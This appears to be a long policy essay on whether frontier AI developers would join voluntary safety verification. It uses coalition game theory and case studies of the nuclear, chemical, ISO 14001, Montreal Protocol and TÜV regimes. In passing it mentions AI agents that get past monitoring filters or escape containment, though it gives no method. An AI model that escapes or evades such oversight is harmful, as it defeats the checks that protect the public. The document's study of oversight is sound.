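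A club of incumbents could therefore use safety requirements to shut out competitors. It might require expensive monitoring software that its members already own, or let them vote on whether a rival may join. Charging every company the same fee can have a similar effect. A fee of $8.2 million is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 20% for one that earns $41 million. If large customers buy only from certified developers, the smaller company could lose its market even though its agents are well contained.

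The public would then be harmed both by weaker competition and by the lack of an audit that a developer had wanted. Askell and colleagues argue that developers can cooperate on safety while still competing on research, and they distinguish this from the collusion that competition law exists to prevent. But that distinction is hard to maintain when the members of a club decide which of their competitors get a certificate.

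The usual reply is open entry on equal terms. The regime would publish its requirements and admit any developer that accepted the checks, without asking that developer's rivals. Newcomers would get the same tests, access to warnings and right to appeal as existing participants. An independent verifier could still refuse a certificate to a developer that failed, but it would have to cite the requirement the developer had not met and the evidence.

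Open entry would remove the most obvious abuses, but some developers would still find the terms harder to afford than others. Fees could rise with revenue, so the largest developers would pay more, as they may do anyway under the alliance model. The regime would also need enough evaluators to avoid long queues, since a newcomer that waits a year for its first inspection is excluded for that year even if the rules allow it to join. Some members might lose interest once a certificate no longer set them apart from competitors.

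Identical requirements can still exclude some developers. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot meet a rule that requires it to monitor every running copy. If no other safeguard would control the danger, failing to meet the rule may be a fair reason to refuse a certificate. But if stricter testing before publication would reduce the risk just as much, insisting on monitoring would mainly protect the companies that sell closed models.

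## How many developers will join without compulsion?

Even if a regime admits every developer on equal terms, each one still has to decide whether joining is worthwhile, which depends partly on how many others join. Economists have studied this choice mainly in price-fixing cartels and environmental treaties, where members take on a burden and outsiders share the benefit.

### When a group is stable

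*On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel and sell less to raise the price. The other firms sell at the same higher price without limiting their sales, so they always earn more than the members. The economist George Stigler had noticed the same problem with mergers, where the promoter could expect every encouragement from other firms "except participation".

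It might seem that every cartel must therefore collapse. But when a member leaves, fewer firms hold back, the price falls, and the leaver may end up worse off than before. d'Aspremont and colleagues test for this with two conditions. Write member(k) and outsider(k) for what each kind of firm earns when the group has k members:

- Internal stability: outsider(k − 1) ≤ member(k), so no member gains by leaving.
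- External stability: member(k + 1) ≤ outsider(k), so no outsider gains by joining.

A group that meets both conditions is a stable coalition. At least one always exists when the number of firms is finite. You can find one by starting with a single member and adding firms as long as joining is profitable. The coalition may be small, however. In the paper's worked example, the only stable cartel has three members, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred.

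*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) applied this reasoning to treaties, which no third party can enforce. *The economics of international agreements* (Barrett, 1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives an example with ten identical countries that can each cut pollution. When three sign, each signatory gets a net benefit of 4,600 and each outsider gets 6,200. An outsider that signed as the fourth member would get only 5,600, so none of them joins. The treaty raises the total net benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, but full cooperation would raise it to 200,000, so the treaty achieves about 12% of the possible gain.

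The number of countries that sign a treaty depends on the assumed costs and benefits, and can range from none to all. But if many countries share the problem, either few of them join or many join and the treaty changes little. One country's departure barely affects the rest, so they have no reason to cut back their own efforts much in response, and the country that left loses little. There are few frontier developers, so each one's departure should matter more.

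### The payoffs for five developers

Suppose that each participant's effort costs it 8 and is worth 3 to each of the five developers, including itself. These figures are invented, and the unit could be millions of dollars a year. If k developers participate, each participant gets 3k − 8 and each outsider gets 3k.

| Participants | Each participant gets | Each outsider gets | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
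| 0 | — | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | −2 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 21 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 |
| 5 | 7 | — | 35 |

The developers first choose whether to join. Those that join then decide together whether to go ahead with the audits. If only one or two joined, they would lose money by going ahead, so they would call the audits off and everyone would get 0.

The stable number of participants is three. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop, and the leaver's payoff falls from 1 to 0. Outsiders stay out because joining would reduce their payoff from 9 to 4. Larger groups are unstable because any participant can gain by leaving, which raises its payoff from 4 to 9 in a group of four and from 7 to 12 in a group of five. With three participants, the five developers get 21 in total, compared with 35 if they all took part.

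This calculation predicts how many developers join but not which ones, and every developer would rather be outside. If they announce their decisions in turn, the first two can refuse, knowing that the last three will then have to join to get anything. If they all decide at once and can't coordinate, they may get nothing. In the equilibrium where all five behave alike, each joins with a probability of about 22%, and three or more join only about 7% of the time. So a group that would be stable once formed may still need someone to organise it.

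### Why a member benefit can shrink the group

If each participant also receives a member benefit, m, joining changes a developer's own payoff by 3 − 8 + m, or m − 5. When m is above 5, each developer gains by joining whatever the others do, so all five join. A smaller benefit can reduce the number that join.

| Member benefit | Smallest group that gains from the audits | Stable size |
|---|---|---|
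| Below 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Between 2 and 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Above 5 | 1 | 5 |

At m = 4, two participants get 2 each, so they would continue without a third. The third gets 5 if it stays and 6 if it leaves, so it leaves. Without the member benefit, it would stay because its departure would end the audits. The benefit makes joining more attractive, but it also makes the audits less dependent on any one participant.

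The developers' total rises from 21 to 22 because the two participants receive 8 in member benefits. But only two companies are now audited, and the value each developer gets from the lower risk falls from 9 to 6. The public is also less safe and receives no member benefits to make up for it.

Finus and Rübbelke (2008), in *Coalition Formation and the Ancillary Benefits of Climate Policy*, found this effect in a model where countries either cut emissions or do nothing, and the private benefit of cutting is local, such as cleaner air. In two other versions, where countries could choose how much to cut, the private benefit led both signatories and outsiders to cut more but left the incentive to free ride mostly unchanged.

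In those versions, outsiders could get the local benefit from their own cuts, much as developer E could hire a consultant instead of joining. A benefit that only members can get works better when effort is adjustable. With the FAO report's figures, a member-only benefit of just over 600 would keep a fourth country in the treaty, but keeping all ten would take a benefit of more than 12,600 each. A small member benefit is therefore most likely to backfire if audits are all or nothing.

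The stability test also assumes that developers look only one step ahead. At m = 4, a member of a group of four gets 8 and would get 9 just after leaving. But one of the remaining three would then leave too, and the first leaver would end up with 6. A developer that foresees this will stay, so a group of four can be stable. A group of five cannot, because a single departure would leave a stable group of four, and the leaver would get 12 instead of 11. With no member benefit, foresight does not help, because the group shrinks to three and an outsider's 9 is still better than the 7 each developer gets when all take part.

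Actual participation in 2026 does not fit the stable group of three very well. All four developers in METR's published pilot stayed to the end, and Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators before any rival. Perhaps the private benefits of these audits were large compared with the burden on developers, which METR's lenient terms kept low.

Fewer developers might join if audits became more demanding. Suppose a light review costs the reviewed developer 2 and brings it a private benefit of 1.5, and the resulting fall in risk is worth 1 to every developer. Each developer then gains 0.5 by joining, whatever the others do. If all five join, the lower risk is worth 5 to each. Thorough audits of only three developers would lower risk by an amount worth 9 to each. Light reviews of every developer can therefore improve safety less than thorough audits of a few.

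### Requiring everyone to join

A minimum participation clause makes an agreement binding only once a stated number or share of the parties have joined. If the clause requires all five developers, a single refusal means no audits, so each developer compares 7 for signing with 0 for refusing. All five sign if they believe that one refusal would keep the agreement from taking effect.

But if E refuses, the other four would gain 4 each by going ahead without it. They could do this by dropping the clause or signing a new agreement, and E would then get 12. If E expects that, it refuses. D can then reason the same way about the remaining three, who would still gain 1 each. This reasoning stops at three, because if one of them refused, the other two would lose money by continuing. A clause requiring three participants is therefore credible, but three would have joined without it.

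A clause is more effective if it is hard to replace. If a new agreement would cost each of the four companies more than 4 in legal fees and delay, they would not make one, and the requirement that all five join would become credible. A requirement that four join is easier to believe, since the three left after a refusal would give up if starting again cost them more than 1 each. A member benefit weakens the threat, because at m = 4 the four remaining developers would each gain 8 by going ahead without E.

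Requiring every developer to sign also lets one company block the agreement for reasons unrelated to free riding, such as a change of chief executive. If each of five developers again has an independent 90% chance of being able to sign, requiring four signatures instead of five raises the chance of success from 59% to 92%. But when all five can sign, the lower requirement gives each of them a reason to stay out and let the other four sign.

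Harsh penalties for breaking the rules do not solve this problem, because a developer can avoid them by never signing. Barrett (1998) concluded that international cooperation is limited by the difficulty of deterring free riders, not of making signatories comply. In the example, fines for failed audits would not affect a developer that gets 9 by staying outside.

### Penalties on outsiders

The economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015 that countries wanting to limit climate change form a "climate club". As Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) describe it in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, the members would adopt a common carbon tax and put a tariff on imports from everyone else. Unlike Buchanan's clubs, Nordhaus's makes outsiders worse off than they would be without it. If the threat works completely, every country joins and nobody pays the tariff.

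In the five-developer example, suppose each participant can impose a penalty of 2 on each outsider. Before penalties, joining still leaves a developer 5 worse off, but it now avoids a penalty from every participant. A developer is therefore better off joining once more than 5/2 others, meaning at least three, have joined. With three already in, D gets 3 by staying out and 4 by joining, so it joins. E then gets 4 by staying out and 7 by joining, so it joins too.

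Because of this tipping point, developers deciding on their own could either all join or all refuse. Each developer does best by joining if it expects the others to join, but by refusing if it expects them to refuse, because then nobody would be there to impose a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg show that other combinations of costs and penalties can lead to full, partial or no participation.

Nordhaus's results depend on an agreement, made before the club forms, that outsiders will not retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg find that promise hard to believe. If E responded to the penalty by reducing each of the four participants' payoffs from 4 to 2, they would be tempted to offer E a truce. E would then have a payoff of 12 and no reason to join. When outsiders can retaliate, the model no longer has any case in which joining is always the best choice. Barrett (2008) adds in *Climate treaties and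 the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may lack legitimacy as well as credibility.

Barrett and Dannenberg also tested the idea in a laboratory. Each player could keep a contribution worth 5 or give it up so that every player received 2. Each player therefore always earned 3 more by keeping it, although the group did better when everyone gave. In a separate game, the players could gain by lowering tariffs on each other. They voted on whether to link the two games, so that anyone who failed to contribute could face tariffs.

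In one version, a single vote was enough to link the games for everybody. In the other, the link took effect only if the number of votes for it passed the tipping point, much like a minimum participation clause. Groups tried the link more often when one vote was enough, but they were then less likely to reach full cooperation. Overall, groups did better when the votes had to pass the tipping point, especially when the gains from cooperating on tariffs were relatively small.

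The experiment supports waiting until enough developers have agreed before threatening the rest. It is weaker evidence that the threat would work on a real company, because the experimenters enforced the rules. Competing developers would have to find a penalty that is lawful, hurts an outsider and does not make the outsider's products more dangerous.

### When developers differ or deal with each other repeatedly

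The calculations so far treat the five developers as identical. If some have more to gain than others, it is easier to see who would start a regime. Suppose each participant's effort is worth 9 to A, the market leader, and still 3 to each of the others. A would then pay for its own audit even if nobody else did. It could also offer each of the other four slightly more than 5 to join, since each of their audits is worth 9 to A. All five would take part, and A would still gain overall.

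That arrangement needs side payments between competitors, which the cartel model rules out and a competition authority might question. Differences between developers can also reduce participation. Suppose E's audit would cost it 20, perhaps because it has more secrets to protect, while all five developers together would gain only 15 from the audit. No bargain among them would get E to join, even if the public's gain were far larger.

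Participants who deal with each other repeatedly can punish those who leave. Suppose the audits happen every year, and the participants agree to end them for good if anyone leaves. A developer that leaves gets 12 this year instead of 7, but then loses 7 in every later year. Staying is better for a developer that values a payoff next year at more than about 42% of the same payoff now. A developer that thinks the race has a 70% chance of being over by next year would leave.

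Ending the audits would also hurt the four developers that stayed, since they could get 4 a year each by continuing. Barrett therefore modelled repeated treaties whose punishments the other countries would not want to call off. Even then, a treaty could do little when many countries shared the resource.

Askell and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI companies. They imagine two developers that can each develop responsibly or cut corners. If p is the chance that the other will be responsible, a developer does better by being responsible when

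p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here a is a developer's payoff if both developers are responsible, b if it alone is, c if only the other is, and d if neither is. Cooperation becomes more likely as trust (p) increases, as both being responsible brings a higher payoff (a), and as a developer loses less by being responsible alone (b). It also becomes more likely when a developer gains less by exploiting a responsible rival (c) and loses more if neither is responsible (d).

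With a = 6, b = −4, c = 8 and d = 0, a developer won't cooperate however much it trusts its rival, because exploiting a careful rival yields 8 and joining it yields only 6. If careless companies lost customers and c fell to 4, a developer would cooperate when p, the chance that its rival is careful, was above two-thirds. If careful companies also lost less business to careless ones, so that b rose to −1, p would only have to be above one-third. Audits can help by giving each company evidence about the other, and they may also let customers reward the careful one.

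Askell and colleagues assume that companies gain at least a moderate advantage from being first, and that each can see what the others are doing. They acknowledge that real companies can be partly responsible, or can cut corners unintentionally. They expect cooperation to be hardest between close frontrunners, where saving a little time can change who leads. Repeated dealings usually help because the companies can build trust early. They would help less if capability leapt suddenly, since one decision might then settle the race.

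### Voluntary commitments in a race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers. Each can take safety precautions at every step or skip them. In the main example, a developer that skips them avoids a cost of 1 per step and moves 1.5 times as fast. The two share a benefit of 4 at each of about 100 steps, and the winner gets a prize of 10,000, which they split if they finish together. A winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained.

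At this speed, if the chance of that disaster is below 33%, the developers do better as a group by skipping the precautions. If it is above 78%, they do better as a group by taking them, and competition leads them to do so anyway. Between 33% and 78%, both would be better off if both took precautions, but competition favours skipping them.

Han and colleagues then let the developers commit to safety before the race. The commitment binds only if both accept it, and the other developer or an outside institution can slow down a developer that breaks it. A developer that openly refuses faces no sanction. They simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies succeed. Commitments with sanctions reduced careless behaviour in the middle range without discouraging risk-taking when the chance of disaster was low. Punishing every careless developer, committed or not, suppressed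 risk-taking even then.

The commitments work partly because developers that commit are careful only towards others that do the same. A developer that refuses cannot get ahead by skipping precautions, because its rivals then skip them too. This is harder to arrange among five developers, A to E. A cannot contain its agents carefully when competing with B and carelessly when competing with E, so E's refusal might end the precautions everywhere. In the model, weak punishment also leads some developers to promise to be careful and then cheat.

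The model also leaves out harm to the public. In it, a disaster wipes out the careless winner's gains and harms nobody else, so the 33% threshold is the risk above which caution benefits the developers. If an accident could hurt millions of people, precautions would be worthwhile at much lower risks. The result supports sanctions for broken promises much better than it supports leaving developers free to refuse.

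### A matchmaker that charges for deals

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a scheme meant to make participation profitable enough that no one has to compel it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most mental tasks. A matchmaker would arrange deals in which two developers share computing power, data or research. It would charge them a fee equal to the harm the deal is expected to cause others by speeding up the race. A fee set this way is called Pigouvian. The matchmaker would spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend.

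For example, suppose a deal would add $20 billion to the combined value of A and B, but arranging it themselves would cost them $25 billion. If the matchmaker charges $10 billion to arrange it, each developer gains $5 billion. They will use the matchmaker as long as its fee is lower than both the cost of a direct deal and the value the deal creates.

After their first deal, A and B might know each other well enough to bypass the matchmaker and save $5 billion each. Kapelko proposes excluding them from later deals if they do. With one deal of this kind per year, the threat of exclusion is enough to deter them if each developer values next year's $5 billion at more than half of this year's. It would do little to deter a developer that expects the race to end soon.

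A winner-takes-all prize also makes the race itself harder to stop. Kapelko builds on an earlier model in which developers may race even when the risk of disaster makes the expected result a loss. Such a range of cases exists whenever

expected damage > I × S / (1 − 2S)

where I is the cost of developing the system and S is the share of its value that goes to the developer that comes second. If I is $10 billion and the second developer gets 25% of the value, the expected damage must exceed $5 billion before this self-defeating race can occur. If the second developer gets 10%, the threshold is $1.25 billion. If it gets nothing, any expected damage is enough.

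The fee would be difficult to set because nobody can currently tell whether a deal would raise the chance of disaster by 0.1 or 0.3 percentage points. For a $10 trillion disaster, the right fee would be $10 billion in the first case and $30 billion in the second. The developers would refuse to pay $30 billion because that is more than the deal was worth. Refusal may be the right outcome for such a dangerous deal, but the matchmaker would then collect nothing for safety research.

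The funded research could also speed up the race if it made models more capable. Kapelko shows that once too much of it does, arranging more deals does not help. The proposal has no supporting data, and it assumes that the gains from sharing are large and that the developers split them equally. Paying the fee would not show that either developer's systems were safe. A verification regime could offer such deals only to developers that pass an audit, which would make the gains from sharing a benefit of membership.

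## What happened in other industries when some stayed out?

The theory of clubs and coalitions predicts that companies will join a safety regime if it brings them large private benefits or puts those that stay out at a disadvantage, and that otherwise many will leave the work to others. Both outcomes have occurred elsewhere. Every American nuclear operator joined its industry's inspection body, and every country in the United Nations joined the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Most chemical companies stayed outside their industry's safety programme, and only a small minority of American plants adopted the environmental standard ISO 14001.

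### Nuclear operators inspect each other

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). INPO's inspectors include people on loan from other utilities, who know from their own plants where faults tend to occur. INPO gives numerical grades and keeps them confidential. Slides by James Ellis, a former head of INPO, list chief executives' involvement and pressure from the rest of the industry among the reasons it works. Ho Nieh, chair of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

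Utilities accepted this partly because they expected an accident at any plant to hurt all of them. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives this as the motive for the industry's support. The damage would be financial as well as reputational, because the federal Price-Anderson Act requires the operators of all other reactors to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that this made the plants each other's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Camacho makes the weaker claim that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

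The regulator also gave INPO's findings some force. King and Lenox (2000) write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a member to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignored its peers therefore risked losing the right to run its plant. The NRC also kept inspecting plants itself, and in the early 1990s the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead.

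INPO's effect on safety is hard to estimate. Camacho reports that the United States has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, but federal regulation and reactor technology changed over the same period, and every American operator joined, so there are no American nonmembers to compare with the members. There is better evidence that INPO benefits the operators themselves. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 1998 that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive told Camacho that even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so following INPO's advice can save a member a lot of money.

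New companies have been slower to join. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors. Many new reactor companies have yet to build anything, so they haven't seen the savings and may regard INPO as more red tape. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less. Nieh has justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, but inspecting less would weaken one of the pressures that made that culture strong.

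Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, and they may all suffer for one company's accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the damage an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to the industry's collective reputation, though Trout works for a company that insures AI. But King and Lenox point out that regulation reduced competition between nuclear utilities, so a utility could lend an engineer to inspect another's plant without giving away much of commercial value. An AI developer's engineers might learn how to take a rival's customers by reading its logs. No AI regulator has powers over a training run like those the NRC has over a reactor.

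When a White House commission considered copying INPO for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its co-chairman said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The main trade association of American chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash has noted that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people consider untrustworthy or dangerous.

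Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, with its ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but the practices did not require specific results. The pollution code required a company to keep reducing its waste but set no amount, so King and Lenox remark that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short. Outsiders could see very little. In 1992, campaigners called 192 participating plants with nine questions about their policies, according to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered all nine.

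King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. The programme included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and the members owned about a third of the plants. For each plant, they added up releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same line of business.

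Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, as the theory of alliances predicts, because they had the most reputation to lose. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to join. They may have wanted advice, or hoped that membership would make them look like everyone else.

After joining the safety programme, members did not improve faster than non-members. Measured by pollution relative to similar plants, they improved by 0.045 points a year less, about a tenth of the typical variation in yearly changes. In absolute terms, non-members' yearly cuts in emissions sped up by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, and members' by about 2. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half over the period.

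King and Lenox are more confident that the programme failed to speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it down. When they compared each firm only with itself over time, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully in the early years. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have helped outsiders improve too, perhaps by drawing attention to companies that had not joined. A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), used a different method to examine 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and also found unfavourable results for members' pollution.

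A voluntary review by industry peers began in 1996, but it did not look for breaches of regulations or measure emissions. From 2005 the association required certification by independent auditors, which every member had to complete by the end of 2007 and renew every three years, according to a draft study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013). Andrew King later wrote for the Tuck School of Business that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had a direct role in improving the programme.

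So far, there is no good evidence that certification improved results. In a published study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions from 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on average. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either.

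One likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems. Suppose a verifier confirms that developer A has a written procedure for reviewing blocked connections, staff assigned to it and a plan for improving it. A could pass every year without the verifier counting how many of its agents got past the filter. Another possible reason is that government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so auditing those activities may have added little.

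Members did better on accidents in the early years. Li and colleagues cite research that found members had fewer workplace accidents than non-members between 1988 and 2001, though their own analysis found no such effect from 1995 onward. The difference between accidents and pollution fits the joint-products model, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

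Like the chemical firms in Responsible Care, frontier AI developers have a shared reputation to protect, their safety frameworks are often vague, and nobody expels them for breaking a promise. The main difference is that frontier AI has fewer than a dozen leading companies, so each can monitor the others in a way that 1,500 chemical firms could not.

### ISO 14001 and the value of a certificate

The International Organization for Standardization launched ISO 14001 in 1996. To be certified, a plant must review its environmental practices, draw up a plan, assign responsibility for it and have a way to correct problems. Any plant may join, even one with a poor record, and it does not have to show that it pollutes less or breaks fewer rules. Plants can audit themselves, but the organisation strongly encourages outside audits, and certified plants have an audit every year.

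*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) treats the standard as a club in Buchanan's sense, whose members get a benefit that outsiders cannot, in this case the right to use a respected name. Setting up the system and getting an audit cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant. All nine state and federal regulators interviewed for the paper saw certification as a sign of some commitment, and one called it the "gold standard", but few would have let a certified plant skip an inspection. Only one of three plant managers thought that consumers noticed certification.

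They then studied 3,709 American plants covered by the Clean Air Act, of which 151, or 4%, had certificates by the end of 2001. They estimated that joining reduced the time a plant spent in breach of air pollution rules by about 7% of the year, or roughly 25 days. The reduction was smaller, at 6.5%, among plants that had never broken the rules. This is a reason to let companies with poor records join, since they have more to improve.

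The estimate depends heavily on a statistical adjustment. The paper reports that, before the adjustment, certified plants were in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a gap of only about one percentage point. (These figures don't fit the paper's own table, which gives an average of 11.4% for the whole sample, even though 96% of the plants had no certificate.) The adjustment is needed because the plants that joined were not typical. They had received more inspections, for instance, and tended to have middling records. To correct for this, Potoski and Prakash assume that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by changing how likely it is to join. If that is wrong, the true effect could be much smaller.

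Responsible Care had different results from ISO 14001, even though the chemical industry modelled its certification on that standard. The studies measured different things, and a plant can obey the rules more often without emitting less. Plants also chose ISO 14001 individually, whereas chemical companies had to accept certification or leave their trade association. A manager who asks for an audit may make more use of it than one who is required to have one. If so, making every developer join could increase the number of audits but lower their average benefit.

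It is encouraging for AI that a certificate may change behaviour even without fines or expulsions. But most plants stayed out, and there are so few frontier developers that 4% of them would be less than one company. Potoski and Prakash also do not claim that the standard would work if the law were weaker. Certified plants had to comply with detailed air pollution law, and inspectors could catch them if they didn't, whereas frontier developers face far less regulation and inspection.

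### The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to cut, and later phase out, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Countries outside it could have benefited from a thicker ozone layer and also from selling CFCs to customers that members no longer supplied, which would have been leakage.

The treaty dealt with both problems. Under its minimum participation clause, it took effect only after ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. Article 4 required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members. A 1990 amendment also banned exports to non-members from 1993, and members agreed to refuse products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it kept to the treaty's limits.

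Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it. As membership grew, countries outside the treaty had more reason to join, because its restrictions on trade with non-members left them fewer trading partners. The restrictions also cost members fairly little, since blocking CFC imports only cut off a supply they were phasing out anyway and protected their own makers of substitutes.

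Countries also had reasons to join besides the trade restrictions. Developing countries had ten extra years to meet the limits, and from 1990 the richer members paid into a fund to cover those countries' additional costs. China and India, which had held out, joined after the fund was created. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and rich countries expected large health benefits from protecting the ozone layer. The membership list doesn't show which of these reasons mattered most. Because the holdouts joined, there is also little evidence of how the restrictions would have affected a large country that refused for decades.

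Other industries resemble AI most closely on leakage, since an outsider may sell what participants hold back. But a trade restriction on AI would be much harder to enforce. Customs officers can stop a tank of CFCs at a port, whereas people can copy a model's weights over the internet. Products made with a model would be even harder to restrict. In 1993 the members of the Montreal Protocol decided that they could not feasibly restrict goods made using CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals. A program written by an outsider's AI model poses the same problem, because a buyer who inspects the program will not find the model in it.

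The Protocol's members were also governments, which control their borders. If A, B, C and D agreed to cut off E's customers, a competition authority might treat them as a cartel.

### Boiler owners who became the TÜV

Boilers were dangerous, and their users set up the inspection associations that became the TÜV. The first was in Mannheim, and other German cities copied it. German states later accepted the associations' inspections in place of official ones, which gave members another reason to belong.

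These boiler inspection clubs were easy to start because factory owners got nearly all of the benefit of inspecting their own boilers. An owner whose boiler exploded could lose the factory and some of his workers, so inspection was worthwhile even if the factory next door refused it. An explosion at an uninspected factory rarely did much damage further away.

Banks and hospitals that use AI agents are in a position partly similar to that of factory owners with boilers, since a failed agent can damage their own business. They could pool money to test the agents they buy. But they cannot give an inspector access to the AI developer, as a factory owner could give an inspector access to the inside of a boiler.

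### Five points of comparison

The table sets the cases beside frontier AI. Its entries on reputation and member benefits are rough judgements.

| | Number of members | Visibility of violations | Shared reputation | Member benefits | Penalty for staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | 27, all US nuclear utilities | High for inspectors, low for the public | Very strong | Large: fewer shutdowns, better insurance | Harder or costlier insurance |
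| Responsible Care | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 firms studied | Emissions public, management practices hidden | Strong | Modest: advice, public image | Loss of trade association membership |
| ISO 14001 | 151 of 3,709 US plants studied | Auditors see the system, regulators see breaches | Weak | Modest: a respected certificate | None |
| Montreal Protocol | Every UN member | Fairly high for trade in the chemicals | Weak | Large for poorer countries: funding | Trade restrictions |
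| Early TÜV | More than 20 founders | High for inspectors | Weak | Large: safer boilers, insurance | None at first |
| Frontier AI | Under a dozen leading developers | Low inside the company | Probably strong | Uncertain | None so far |

Having few members to recruit helps but is not essential. INPO had few utilities to persuade, while the Montreal Protocol brought in nearly 200 countries by changing what they gained by joining and lost by refusing. These were the only two cases in which everyone joined, and in both, a company or country that stayed out had something to lose. This suggests that incentives matter, but two cases are too few to tell whether the penalties or the benefits did more.

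Companies start safety programmes to protect a shared reputation, but that motive may not make them safer. Both INPO and Responsible Care followed a disaster that turned the public against a whole industry. King and Lenox observe that a trade association can protect its members' reputation without dealing with the problem itself. This works better when nobody outside can check. At a nuclear plant, expert inspectors could see the faults, and a regulator could act on what they found.

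King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". Responsible Care later added outside auditors but no strong penalties, and its results did not measurably improve. This fits their view, but the audits' weak content could explain the lack of improvement just as well.

Frontier AI's biggest disadvantage is poor visibility. American law already required thousands of chemical plants, whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, to report their toxic releases every year, which allowed King and Lenox to discover that the programme was not working. They thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers publish no comparable record of how often their agents escape control, so an AI safety programme could fail for a decade, as Responsible Care seems to have done, and nobody could show that its members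 were no safer than non-members.

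## What can be checked about a developer that stays outside?

Developer E can refuse to let a verifier in, but other people still have evidence about it. Anyone can test the models it releases and read what it publishes. Chip makers and cloud companies know roughly how much computing power it has, and its own staff know far more. A verifier can use all of this evidence without E's consent, though it may need consent from others, such as a cloud company.

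A regime might want to know about a model's properties, the company's practices, or the pace and scale of its work. The table shows how much a verifier could learn from each kind of evidence, assuming the verifier can get it.

| Evidence | Model properties | Company practices | Pace or scale | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of released models | Yes | Very little | Indirectly, from the quality of each release | Models used only inside the company |
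| Published documents | What the company chooses to report | On paper | Sometimes | Whatever the company leaves out |
| Chip sales and views of data centres | No | No | An upper limit | What the chips are doing |
| Cloud companies' records | No | Very little | Yes, for rented chips | Data centres the developer owns |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Silence proves nothing |

The most serious gap in what outsiders can check is the models that E uses only internally. METR's pilot was about such models, but at E only a whistleblower could reveal much about them.

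### Testing a model without its developer

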